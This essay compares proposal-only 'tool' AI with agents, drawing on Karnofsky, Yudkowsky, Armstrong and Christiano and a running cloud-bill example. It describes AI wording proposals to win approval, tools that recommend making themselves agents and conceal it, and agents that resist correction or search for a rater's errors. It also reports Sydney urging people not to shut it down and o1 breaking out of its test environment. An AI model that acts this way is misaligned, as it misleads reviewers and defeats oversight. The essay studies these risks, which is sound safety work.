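# AI systems that propose options and leave the action to people

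## The difference between proposing and acting

A proposal-only system is an AI that outputs options, plans or predictions but has no means of carrying them out. A person reads the output, decides what to do, and does it. An AI agent also takes the action. Route planners have been proposal-only for years, while many of the coding and office assistants now on sale can act on their own. People who worry about the safety of very capable AI have argued since at least 2011 over whether limiting such a system to proposals would make it safer. Engineers of remote-controlled machinery had taken up much the same division of labour decades earlier.

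Suppose a company rents its servers from a cloud provider and thinks the monthly bill is too high. It gives an AI the billing records and usage logs and asks it to reduce the bill. In one version, the AI returns three plans: shut down forty servers that are idle nearly all month, sign a one-year contract for a lower hourly price, or move old backups to slower, cheaper storage. Each plan lists its estimated saving and what might go wrong, and an engineer picks one or none. In the other version, the AI also has the passwords. It compares the same three plans, chooses the first and shuts down the servers itself.

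Suppose one of the forty servers is used only to run the monthly payroll. The AI could make the same analysis and the same mistake whether it proposes removing the server or removes it itself. A proposal gives someone a chance to notice the mistake before the server is removed, whereas if the AI acts, the company finds out on payday.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, based a safety proposal on this observation. He was assessing the Singularity Institute, a charity that hoped to design a "Friendly" AI, meaning one whose goals would make it safe to release. He discussed the idea by phone and email with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). A year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued for it on the forum LessWrong under the name "tool"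 AI.

Karnofsky began by doubting that anyone could get the goals right. Even if a hundred of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the argument for an AI's friendliness and found no flaw, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. His intuition was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them, and that switching on an all-powerful agent gives people no chance to do either.

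An agent and a tool both start by calculating, from an existing body of data D, the action A that would maximise some parameter P. The agent then executes A. The tool instead summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what would probably happen as it was carried out, and which other actions would also score well on P. For the cloud bill, D is the billing records and logs, P is the money saved, and A is shutting down the forty servers.

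In the emails, Karnofsky wrote this out as a short program. It turns the user's request into a scoring function U, predicts the outcome *f*(*a*, D) of every possible action *a*, and finds the action for which U(*f*(*a*, D)) is greatest. The last line reports that action. If that line executed the action instead, the program would be an agent. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function *f* would need abilities beyond those of people and computers at the time. Tallinn answered that *f* was the part that worried him.

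Google Maps was the everyday model for AI systems that propose options and leave the action to people. The software scores possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, but it does not drive the car. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another.

Karnofsky concluded from this that such a system need not want anything. The tool's instructions are to calculate what would maximise P and then explain the calculation, not to maximise P. He therefore argued that describing the program as "wanting" something is a category error. It may misread a question and rank a bad option first, but it has no reason to trick the reader, because it is not trying to raise anything that goes up when the reader agrees. He distinguished the tool from the "oracle AI" of earlier discussions, which he took to be an AI with its own goals that people lock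 in a box and question.

The argument requires calculating and reporting to be separate parts of the program, so that a programmer can rewrite the reporting without changing the calculation. Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software met this condition, and he suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence itself is divided into these steps. Today's language models fit this description less well, because the same trained network writes both the plan and the account of the plan, and there may be no scoring function for a programmer to print out beside it. Telling such a system to report does not determine whether it has a stake in the reader's answer, which depends on how its developers trained it. Another worry is that everything now depends on the report. *Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) describes the ability to summarise as "nearly the entirety of the problem".

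Karnofsky told Tallinn that a powerful tool would be "enormously dangerous" in greedy or malicious hands, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. Turning a tool into an agent is also not hard. Tallinn asked whether a simple outer loop that keeps querying the predictor and acts on the answers would do this, and Karnofsky replied that it probably would, though not definitely. In a comment on the 2012 post, a systems administrator described routinely writing programs that answer a question and, once they answer reliably, giving them the power to act with as little human input as possible. The administrator added that learning to do this safely took long experience and many errors, and that surprises still happened.

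### Ten levels and four stages

By the late 1970s, engineers had mapped the stages between a system that only answers and one that acts. Divers were dying in the North Sea, and nobody could yet build a robot that could do one-off jobs on the seabed by itself. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a person at the surface and a computer might share control of an underwater vehicle and its mechanical arm. Their laboratory at MIT was developing one such arrangement, in which an operator could teach an arm to take a nut off a bolt, run the routine with one button, and take back control by pulling the stick.

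This work produced a ten-level scale of automation that people still cite. The table follows the 2000 wording by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, which differs slightly from the original, and adds what each level would mean for the cloud bill.

| Level | What the computer does | The cloud bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The engineer goes through the bill alone |
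| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The AI lists every saving it can find |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | The AI returns three plans |
| 4 | Suggests one | The AI recommends the shutdown |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The engineer clicks "approve" and the AI shuts the servers down |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The shutdown goes ahead at midnight unless the engineer objects |
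| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The engineer finds a message in the morning |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The engineer has to ask what changed |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The AI mentions the changes it rates as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The AI runs the account and the engineer has no say |

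Proposal-only systems are at levels 2 to 4. The AI's share of the decision varies considerably even within this range, since at level 3 it has already ruled out all but three plans.

The engineer says yes or no at both level 4 and level 5, but only at level 5 does the AI, or software under its control, hold the passwords. Only a rule somewhere in the system stops it from using them before the engineer approves, and a bug or a careless setting can remove that rule. If the engineer doesn't respond, perhaps because they are at lunch, the AI takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

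A single ladder also combines tasks that a designer might want to treat separately. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided the work into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. The cloud-bill AI might collect usage logs every hour and identify idle servers without human help. It might then offer three plans, which is a moderate degree of automation for the decision stage, and play no part in carrying any of them out. So a system can be highly automated in the earlier stages and still be proposal-only, because the term requires people to carry out the decision but leaves much about the other stages open.

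The division between proposing and acting is less clear when the AI gathers information, because finding something out is sometimes an action. For example, the quickest way to learn whether anyone needs a server is to switch it off and see whether anyone complains. Karnofsky's answer, which another forum member reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is that a tool takes its existing data as fixed, perhaps with a short list of safe, preset ways to fetch more. If other data would help, the tool explains what it suggests collecting and why, and people decide whether to collect it. They could stop reviewing particular kinds of request once experience had shown that those steps work as intended. For the cloud bill, this means giving the AI read-only access to the servers.

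Newer scales classify AI agents by the role left to the person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels, ordered by increasing autonomy, in which the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The approver is fourth, so a system that seeks approval counts as highly autonomous, whereas acting on approval was halfway up the 1978 scale. The framework also treats autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a company can deliberately keep a very capable AI at a low level of autonomy, as in a proposal-only design.

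Software engineers already decide task by task whether an AI system should propose or act, so the same model may well do both in one day. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, which discusses coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, Osmani (2026) recommends low autonomy where an engineer wants to limit risk and keep the work reversible, and higher autonomy for well-specified jobs. For each action, he asks what level of autonomy the task deserves and what checking would justify that level.

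### Who reviews, and what they see

The scales count the person as one party, but the term covers two roles. The *reviewer* accepts, rejects or changes proposals while the system is in use. In the running example, this is the engineer. An *overseer* is the person or system whose approval developers build or train an agent to seek. One person can fill both roles. Often, though, the overseer's work consists of rating the AI's answers during training and ends before the company buys the product, and the engineer never learns what kinds of answers the overseer rated highly.

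The reviewer sees an *option set*, the alternatives that the AI presents to a person at one decision, including doing nothing. The engineer with three plans therefore has four options, and it is easy to forget that doing nothing is one of them if the screen shows only the plans.

An *approval gate* is a point in a workflow where work stops until a reviewer agrees. Level 5 has an approval gate, but Level 6 has only a veto, so the work proceeds if the reviewer does nothing. A system that only proposes has a kind of gate by default, because a person has to carry out the action.

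Requiring approval achieves little if the reviewer cannot judge the proposals. *Reviewability* is how well a given reviewer, with given time and tools, can tell good proposals from bad ones. Even a clear proposal can be hard to review. If an AI system proposes deleting forty servers and lists only their serial numbers, an engineer with ten minutes can check almost nothing. If one of those servers runs payroll, including three months of activity for each machine would reveal it through a spike at the end of every month. A colleague who set up the payroll system might have recognized the server from its serial number.

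### What a proposal-only design promises

A company that keeps its AI from acting loses at least some speed, which is a large part of the commercial case for agents. In return, it hopes to gain time to object. Before the plan is carried out, someone can read it, ask a colleague, or sleep on it. Karnofsky found this feedback missing from the launch of a "Friendly" agent. The extra time only helps if the reviewer spends it examining the plan, and an engineer who gets thirty plans a day may not.

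The company also hopes to have a record of what was intended, since the plan is written down before anything happens. If the payroll fails, the company can check which servers the AI listed, what saving it predicted, and what the engineer agreed to. An agent can keep a log too, but a log written after acting may include reasons that played no part in the choice. The reasons given in a proposal may also differ from the ones that led the AI to rank that plan first.

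The company hopes the AI will have no direct effect on the world, but a plan that an engineer follows without understanding it changes the world about as much as an agent would. Tallinn's more basic doubt was that a powerful enough system might do damage while working out its answer, for instance by seizing computing resources to find or test it. This concern is remote for an AI with read-only access to some billing records, but less remote for one that can run code while it plans.

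Each of these benefits depends on how reviewers handle the proposals as well as on the design. Researchers could test how reviewers behave by leaving the payroll server on the list, giving the plan to a hundred engineers, and counting how many remove it.

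## How a proposal can steer the person who reads it

Whether engineers remove the payroll server would depend partly on how the AI words the plan. It could list the forty servers by name, or write only "remove unused capacity". Both texts describe the same shutdown, but the company may act differently depending on which one it reads. Critics of tool AI have argued on this basis that showing someone a plan is already an action, because it affects what the reader does.

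In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, objected that nobody had specified a tool AI, though he allowed that one might turn out to be the best design. He called an instruction to make suggestions and do nothing else "just more English" rather than a specification, and he went through Karnofsky's short program looking for the parts that lacked a method.

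### Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky's program scores every possible action and reports the best. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't do this. Route-finding software uses rules of thumb to skip most routes, and some of the faster methods guarantee only that the result is within a known factor of the best one. Open-ended problems have far more possible plans, so the search has to skip nearly all of them. The proposed plan therefore depends on both the score and which plans the search tends to generate.

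Some high-scoring plans will be harmful, and a search can find them without any intent to cause harm. In the cloud bill example, the score is the money saved. Deleting old backups saves more than moving them to cheaper storage, so deletion ranks higher if the score doesn't account for recovering from a disk failure.

*Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, an online reading group's discussion, summarizes a related argument from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal, so tools would share the problems of agents. One participant disagreed, arguing that anyone can pause an ordinary constraint solver halfway and predict its next step exactly. The participant made an exception, now a large one, for searches too opaque to inspect this way, such as those using neural networks.

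Yudkowsky then turned to the last line of the program, which reports the chosen action. A report short enough to read has to leave out nearly all of the reasoning behind the action. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of positions. An AI might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could check by hand that the protein would fold as predicted.

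When a person asks what effect a plan will have, Yudkowsky argued, they mean the effects they care about. He imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. An AI that doesn't know people value music has no reason to mention the loss. It might also offer to free up computer storage without mentioning that the plan overwrites everyone's music. Telling it to report all changes to files doesn't solve the problem, because the AI's own working files change too, and a complete list of consequences would take too long to read.

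A good report requires a model of what the reader cares about, and this requirement was central to the exchange between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky. Karnofsky hoped that a tool would let people avoid specifying human values for a machine, or at least let them do it by experiment. Yudkowsky thought people would still have to do much of that work, because the machine had to choose what to tell them.

### Karnofsky's condition on the display

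Karnofsky answered in the comments with a more exact proposal. He based it on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, because AIXI at least has equations. A program would compute the highest-scoring policy and print it using a fixed algorithm "not driven by a utility function". A second fixed algorithm would answer questions about the policy's effects, and the program would contain no code for carrying anything out. People would examine the output, adjust the scoring until the policy looked safe, and implement it by other means. After enough good results, they might automate more.

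How software chooses the way it displays a proposal matters a great deal. A bar chart on a billing page draws a taller bar for a larger cost, whatever the engineer is likely to do on seeing it. The chart can still mislead, for instance through a bad choice of scale, but the software does not try several charts and keep the one that gets the plan accepted. If an AI chooses its words by their effect on the reader, it is searching for a way to present the plan as well as for the plan itself.

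Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not meet the condition. It predicts using a huge mixture of programs, and nobody knows what the programs' internal quantities refer to, so it has nothing intelligible to print. He thought it possible to build another kind of planner whose thoughts people could read even though it did not reason about what people understand, but he expected this to be hard. He also suspected that ordinary speech already involves choosing words for their consequences.

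Karnofsky pointed to the track record of normal software such as Google Maps. It does not work out a route as a person would, and a dump of its calculations would mean nothing to him, but the map lets him see what it recommends and roughly why. Yudkowsky thought the comparison was too easy and offered the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. That entry blended 107 algorithms, and the reasons for its predictions would be much harder to extract. Karnofsky's intuition was that the winners did have good interfaces for understanding their system and had used them to improve it, and he said he might look into it.

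A fixed display works when its designer can say in advance which effects matter. A cloud company could require every plan to list each deletion, with the date someone last opened the file and whether another copy exists. The designer then chooses what to report only once, and other people can inspect that choice. But the display can miss an effect the designer did not foresee, or list 200,000 deletions without distinguishing the important ones. This tradeoff seems good for bills and routes, but it is worse for an AI that people ask about anything.

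### The plan that uses the AI itself

In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested that a tool AI would repeatedly recommend turning it into an agent. Suppose someone asks the tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the work than anything else they own. So the best plan for almost any goal is to make the AI an agent with that goal, and this plan improves as the AI gets smarter.

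Giving an AI the server passwords is a reasonable way to cut the cloud bill. Server use changes hourly and an engineer checks it only once a month, while the AI could switch machines off every night and on again every morning. A search for the greatest saving would correctly rank this plan above the three on the engineer's screen.

The argument depends on what the search can consider. A route planner searches only over roads, so it can't propose letting the software drive. If the cloud-bill AI can only combine items from a menu (resize, move, shut down, sign a contract), it can't propose that someone give it the passwords. Armstrong's conclusion requires a search over plans of any kind, including plans that use the AI's own software. In the comments he said he could construct a toy situation in which the tool's top plan was to make itself an agent, but that finding out how far the example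 generalises would be a much longer project.

One commenter objected that a tool defaults to doing nothing, so an instruction to do a finite task "and stop" would not produce an agent that keeps going. Armstrong answered that an AI told to suggest a plan and stop can obey perfectly and still suggest a plan that turns the AI into an agent.

A reviewer can refuse a plan that openly asks for control, such as "give the AI the administrator passwords". Armstrong's subtler cases are harder to refuse because nobody is explicitly asked to give the AI control. A complicated plan might create an agent as a side effect, or people might consult the tool so often, and follow it so regularly, that it acts through them. Suppose the fourth plan on the screen reads "install a nightly script that applies the current savings list". The engineer approves it once, and from then on the system acts without asking.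 Refusal protects the company only if the engineer can tell from the description what the plan would set up.

Armstrong also suggested that the tool might be motivated to conceal this part of its plan, depending on how people had programmed its preferences. This further assumes that concealment raises the tool's score, which depends on exactly what the program is scoring.

### Content, description and the reader's reaction

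Imagine that the AI has found the plan to delete the backups, and that the screen shows this:

*Consolidate storage. Keep a single copy of each file on the main servers and remove duplicates. No effect on running services. Saves $5,000 a month.*

Every sentence in the proposal is true. Backups are duplicates, and deleting them doesn't interrupt anything until a disk fails and the company has nothing to restore from. An engineer could approve the proposal between two meetings. The trouble could have come from three places, and taking away the AI's passwords affects each one differently.

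The plan itself can be harmful, as when an AI proposes deleting all backups because its score left out recovery. Removing the AI's power to execute plans helps most in this case, because an engineer who reads "delete all backups" will almost certainly refuse. It doesn't help when the reader can't see the harm even from a complete and honest account, as in the protein example.

A proposal's summary can hide its harm even if nothing in the system favours hiding it. Most jobs described as "consolidate storage" leave the backups alone, so a reader may not suspect one that deletes them. Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* describes an AI that ranks plans by whether people in the future would agree that the summary was good. A plan to kill all humans, summarised as "cure all humans", could then rank first because nobody would be left to disagree. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist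 Gwern credits Armstrong with the more ordinary point that a summary may omit the downside or frame the suggestion as attractively as possible.

Removing the agent's passwords doesn't improve its description of the work, but it makes that description more important. The engineer now reads it before any files are deleted, rather than afterwards, so it may determine whether they are deleted at all. The engineer also gets a chance to compare the summary with the actual commands before anyone runs them.

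Programmers make this comparison routinely. A coding agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program with a description, and a reviewer can read both. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examines cases where the two do not match, and cites earlier research linking the quality of descriptions to whether reviewers accept the change. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found consistently high similarity in meaning between agents' descriptions and their edits, and suggests automatic checks to flag the exceptions. Such a check would probably pass "consolidate storage", though, because the words fit the commands well and a similarity score would not reflect that the one omitted fact matters more than everything else on the screen.

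The wording of a proposal is no longer accidental if the system chooses plans and wordings by what it predicts will happen after someone reads them. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed that the prediction function in Karnofsky's program could predict either what happens if people carry out action *a* or what happens if the computer outputs *a*. The program could therefore maximise either U(*f*(carry out *a*, D)) or U(*f*(display *a*, D)). Some invented figures show how this small change in the formula affects the backups.

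| What the engineer reads | Monthly saving if carried out | Chance of approval | Expected saving from displaying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delete all backups" | $5,000 | 5% | $250 |
| "Consolidate storage" | $5,000 | 80% | $4,000 |
| "Move old backups to cheaper storage" | $3,000 | 90% | $2,700 |

If the program scores plans as though someone will carry them out, deletion scores highest, and its two descriptions, a blunt one and "consolidate storage," tie at $5,000. A fixed display can then print the blunt description, and the engineer rejects the plan. If the program instead scores the effect of displaying the text, "consolidate storage" scores highest, and the program selects it, without malice or passwords, because that wording leads to the largest saving.

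Yudkowsky's reply includes a medical case of this kind, which he simplified from a reader's comment. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that the patient will certainly die soon, the patient despairs and commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. The answer is also partly self-fulfilling, a problem that arises for pure predictors as well.

Removing the system's power to execute leaves this source of steering in place. It may even concentrate it, because the system can now affect its score only by persuading the reader. The remedy has to change what the system scores. One participant in the *Superintelligence* reading group suggested an AI that is "not a communication consequentialist", meaning that it does not choose its words for their effects. Asked what a person could do to achieve a goal, it would plan as if it had magical control over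 that person's decisions, then express the plan by preset rules. Because the plan assumes that the person will comply, the system gains nothing from persuasion. The proposal does not make the plan itself any safer, and the participant admitted that both the imaginary control and the rules of expression would take real work.

Experiments leave little doubt that text alone can steer people. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), Sabour and colleagues gave conversational agents hidden objectives but no instructions about tactics, and the agents could still lead users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI used selective comparisons and repeated justification to push a ranking it had been assigned beforehand. Personalising such an AI could change people's decisions without a matching change in how they rated it. A company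 that asks its engineers whether they trust an AI assistant might therefore learn nothing about whether the assistant is steering them.

A proposal can also steer someone without any recognisable trick, as "Consolidate storage" might well do, so researchers need to measure the tricks and the results separately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a set of nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 participants, counts manipulative cues in what the model writes and separately compares changes in people's beliefs and behaviour with those of a control group who read static information cards.

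In the work by Sabour and colleagues and in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, the researchers gave the AI its objective. The results are good evidence that an AI whose objective favors a particular answer can influence the reader's answer, but not that a cloud-bill assistant has such an objective.

### Who was right?

Karnofsky gave up part of his case fairly early. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled guessing that experts had good reasons to be unconcerned about AI risk, and that the tool-agent distinction was a strong candidate for one of them. He wrote that he no longer believed this. His longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning also made it extremely hard to see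 how an algorithm reached its answer. He still thought the tool approach had potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

Large language models then arrived and didn't fit either side's picture very well. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, 2023) asked readers to assess the debate eleven years on. JP Addison thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because the new systems were far more general than the tool camp had expected and yet "extremely non-agentic". Testers had to coax OpenAI's GPT-4 into steps that Addison thought it should have managed with even rudimentary agency. Oliver Habryka doubted that the systems were so non-agentic, recalling conversations in which Microsoft's chatbot Sydney tried to persuade people not to shut it down.

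In Karnofsky's favour, general ability did first arrive in systems that answered a question and waited for the next. He had written in 2012 that a tool should be the default picture of advanced AI, and a participant in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a LessWrong discussion, gave him credit for roughly foreseeing this. Another participant recalled an old parable in which an enchanted broom, told to fill a cauldron, floods the room to be certain the cauldron is full. ChatGPT mostly doesn't behave like that, because it interprets requests with considerable common sense. This also weakens Yudkowsky's example of the music collection. A language model has been trained on enough text to predict that people would want to hear about a lost music collection or deleted backups, though it might not tell them.

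The reading that favours Yudkowsky is that the passive systems were a short stage on the way to agents. Daniel Kokotajlo replied to West that development was heading for agents by default, and that he would consider himself very wrong if the leading systems were still basically autocomplete five years later. Developers were selling agents well before then. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, argues that AI companies train models to act because customers and investors want it, and that models become more agent-like as training makes them more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Gwern had thought the danger of planners arising inside a tool was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents.

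Another of West's commenters, RobertM, thought the distinction basically irrelevant to safety, because if training produces a system that makes better plans than people do, it hardly matters whether the system can also carry them out. That seems right for plans that nobody can check, but too strong for plans that people can check. An engineer who reads "delete all backups" in a proposed plan can understand that step and reject it before any files are lost.

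Karnofsky better predicted what the first general systems would look like, while Yudkowsky was closer on what would be hard about them. Karnofsky's condition on the display has held up worst. People rated a language model's answers during its training, so when an engineer reads "consolidate storage", the wording may partly reflect what earlier readers liked.

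## Agents trained on an overseer's approval

If people's ratings shape an AI's behaviour anyway, a developer could build the whole system around them, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. In his essay, available on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, he imagines an "approval-directed agent" named Arthur and an overseer named Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

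Arthur, the agent, predicts what its overseer, Hugh, would say about an action and then acts, so it is not a proposal-only system. Hugh does not need to be present or to click "approve" for each action, as an engineer would.

Approval in training affects which plans the AI comes up with, while an approval gate affects which of those plans the company carries out. A company can have either without the other. A cloud-bill assistant trained on engineers' ratings might shut down servers without asking, while one trained only on money saved might wait for someone to approve each shutdown.

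### Rating actions instead of outcomes

Let *H*(*s*, *a*) be the rating, from 0 to 1, that the overseer would give action *a* in situation *s* after long consideration. Let *U*(*x*) be the value of an outcome *x*. An approval-directed agent and an outcome-maximising agent then choose differently:

- Approval-directed: take the *a* that maximises E[*H*(*s*, *a*)]
- Outcome-maximising: take the *a* that maximises E[*U*(*x*) given *s* and *a*]

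E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability. The approval-directed agent is uncertain about what the overseer would say, while the outcome-maximiser is uncertain about what would happen. In chess, an outcome-maximiser plays whatever wins, including moves that would horrify Hugh, but Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think good.

In the cloud bill example, the agent deletes the backups if *U* is the money saved. But if *H* is the rating of a senior engineer who has had an afternoon to read the commands, deletion scores close to zero, even though nobody wrote a rule about backups.

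The same formula could apply to a system that only proposes options, where each action is a piece of text to show on a screen. An AI that scores wordings by the savings they lead to will choose "consolidate storage". An approval-directed AI would predict how the overseer would rate showing that phrase to a busy engineer, given what the commands do, and a careful overseer would rate it badly.

Arthur, the agent, takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, the overseer, so the less able of the two limits the quality of the decisions. Using Arthur still has advantages over having Hugh do the work himself, because Hugh's ratings are hypothetical. One hypothetical Hugh can oversee many agents, spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a moment, and use computers and assistants that would cost too much in real life. He can also judge very small steps. Christiano suggested that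 Hugh might rate a chess program's choices about which lines to explore, and that billions of well-judged choices of this kind could add up to a player much stronger than Hugh.

How the overseer uses the rating scale also matters. Christiano's example is a bridge that the AI thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, but the same problem arises with the payroll server. Suppose the AI is 99 per cent sure that the server is idle, and believes that the overseer knows for certain whether it is. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, shutting the server down has an expected rating of 0.99 and leaving it on has 0.01, so the AI shuts it down despite a 1 per cent chance that nobody gets paid.

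Suppose the overseer gives a rating of 1 for shutting down an idle server, 0 for shutting down the payroll server, and 0.995 for leaving any server on. If a server has a 99% chance of being idle and a 1% chance of running payroll, shutting it down has an expected rating of 0.99, so leaving it on is the better choice. Christiano recommended penalties that reflect the possible damage in this way, and also low ratings for risky actions even when they turn out well.

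### Why mistakes might be milder

Christiano's main argument for the design is that small mistakes in it are easier to catch and correct. If the overseer, Hugh, is bored and rates everything superficially, the agent, Arthur, will do mediocre work, and somebody will probably notice. An outcome-maximiser with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to resist correction and hide the problem, because correction would lower its score.

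An agent that maximises savings gains from deleting the backups, and gains again if the engineer doesn't find out and restore them. An approval-directed agent gains from concealment only if the overseer would rate it highly. For that to happen, the developer would have to make an unusual mistake about the overseer.

In a later Arbital essay, Christiano extended the argument to what he called act-based agents, which include approval-directed agents, agents that do what the user would tell them to do, and agents that learn the user's preferences about the immediate task. All of them act on what the user wants now rather than on how the world should end up. An AI needs only a very vague understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed. Christiano argued that a wide range of interpretations of a user's wishes, all near the correct one, would be acceptable. An agent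 with any of these interpretations will do things like ask the user and avoid manipulating them, which will let people correct its remaining errors.

Christiano reported an objection from Yudkowsky. An AI that studies people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, define utility slightly wrongly, and then kill its users because doing so maximises utility under that definition. Christiano was not convinced, because a person would find this a comically bad prediction of what people approve of. He thought the question was how hard it would be for an AI to notice that the prediction was bad, or at least uncertain.

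Christiano saw an exception. If developers accidentally specified a different overseer with its own aims, that overseer would approve of actions that looked reasonable to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would find the bug and fix it. He thought this accident unlikely, because a botched description of Hugh would probably not describe anyone.

The argument seems right about careless mistakes. If the overseer's ratings are randomly a little too generous or too harsh, most actions keep roughly their proper place in the ranking. The argument is much less convincing about mistakes that a powerful search can look for.

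### How long is "at length"?

The *H* in the formula may be hard to define. Hugh never considers most of the actions, so someone has to define what he would say if he did. This could be as hard as writing down his values in the first place, because a person who thinks for long enough may change their mind about almost anything. Christiano wrote that after a very long period of reflection, he might care less about the real world or become convinced that he was living in a simulation.

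He responded by shortening the reflection. The exact question he had in mind was how Hugh would rate the action on a scale from 0 to 1 if given a few hours, perhaps at his desk on a normal day. People know roughly what a colleague would say after an afternoon with a problem, and an AI can learn this from examples, but no such examples exist for a thousand years of reflection.

This makes the definition easier but gives up some of the benefit. Hugh was supposed to make up for Arthur's speed by thinking for longer than any real reviewer could. An afternoon is enough time to review a list of forty servers, but not to judge the design of a new drug, unless Hugh has a lot of help.

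Christiano considered several ways for a program to represent the question. In the easiest, a developer describes the overseer in a sentence, which requires a system that can answer questions in ordinary language. He was less comfortable with learning from labelled examples. Today's language models make the easiest approach possible, in that anyone can ask one what a senior engineer would say about a plan after spending an afternoon on it. The answer may be inaccurate, so the developer still has to test it against what real engineers say.

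Developers who train on approval usually collect ratings from people or from another model and train on those, so they don't have to define what an overseer would approve of if he considered an action at length. A rating is clear, but it reflects a judgment made in the time the rater had, which may be much less wise than one made after long consideration.

### Plans the overseer cannot judge

A patient overseer can still lack information the agent has. Suppose the cloud-bill AI learned from years of logs at thousands of companies. It recommends moving one database to another region on Tuesday night, and nobody can find the pattern in the logs that makes this a good idea. The engineer who rates the plan sees a sensible command and a plausible saving, and would see the same things if the pattern showed that the move would fail.

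The overseer could give a low rating to any plan that nobody can explain. This is safe, but it rejects good plans that a competitor training on results will keep. Or the overseer could approve an unexplained plan because similar plans have worked before. People judge many things this way, but the rating then depends on apparent results again, and some earlier plans may only have looked successful.

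Asking the AI to explain a plan helps more when the overseer is missing a reason for it than a reason against it, because an AI that earns approval for the plan gains nothing by raising objections. Christiano hoped that other AI systems would assist the overseer, and that the overseer's abilities would grow along with the agent's. In the act-based essay on Arbital, he added that users need only be close to the AI in ability, and that it seemed fine for a person to take days to evaluate a decision the AI made in seconds.

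He also wanted Hugh to make Arthur consult the real Hugh occasionally in high-stakes settings, even when Arthur had predicted Hugh's answer correctly. This adds an approval gate to an approval-directed design. The consultation is the only way to catch an agent that is confident and wrong, though it looks wasteful when the prediction is right.

### Searching for the rater's mistakes

An overseer will sometimes rate a bad action highly. An agent that considers only three actions may never come across one of these mistakes, but an agent that considers every action it can describe will probably find the worst mistake and rank that action first.

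The more plans an overseer rates, the more the top-rated one tends to be overrated. Suppose the plans are all equally good and the overseer's ratings contain random errors that follow a bell curve. On average, the top-rated plan is overrated by about 0.85 standard deviations when there are three plans, 3.2 when there are a thousand, and 4.9 when there are a million, even though the overseer is equally careful each time. Real errors can be worse than random, because a plan may be described in a way that exploits a particular overseer's habits, such as skimming anything labelled "consolidate".

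In a comment on the act-based essay, Ryan Carey accepted the crater argument for an agent that samples from the kinds of things people ordinarily do. But he argued that an agent that optimises over all actions will look for extreme cases, some of which could be catastrophic.

Christiano had anticipated part of this and suggested on Arbital that Arthur should also choose its internal steps by approval. Hugh would give a low rating to the step "look for actions that Hugh misjudges", so Arthur would not take it. It is difficult to build an agent that works this way throughout. Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether such an agent could be intelligent without goal-directed behaviour appearing inside it.

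Some alignment researchers have since argued for abandoning any design in which the agent aims at good evaluations. If an agent aims to get high marks for saving money safely, saving money safely is only one way to get them. A strong agent would try to fool the grader, while its developers tried to make the grader impossible to fool. These critics would rather train an agent to care directly about lower bills and working payrolls.

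Other researchers reply that a developer has to instil those concerns by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and will sometimes reward the wrong thing. If the agent gets credit whenever the billing page shows a lower number, it may learn to lower that number rather than the actual bill. The critics' best answer is that such an agent at least isn't looking for errors in its own aims, whereas an agent that aims at good evaluations has every reason to look for errors in the grader. How much this helps depends on how far the instilled aims are from the intended ones, which nobody can measure very well.

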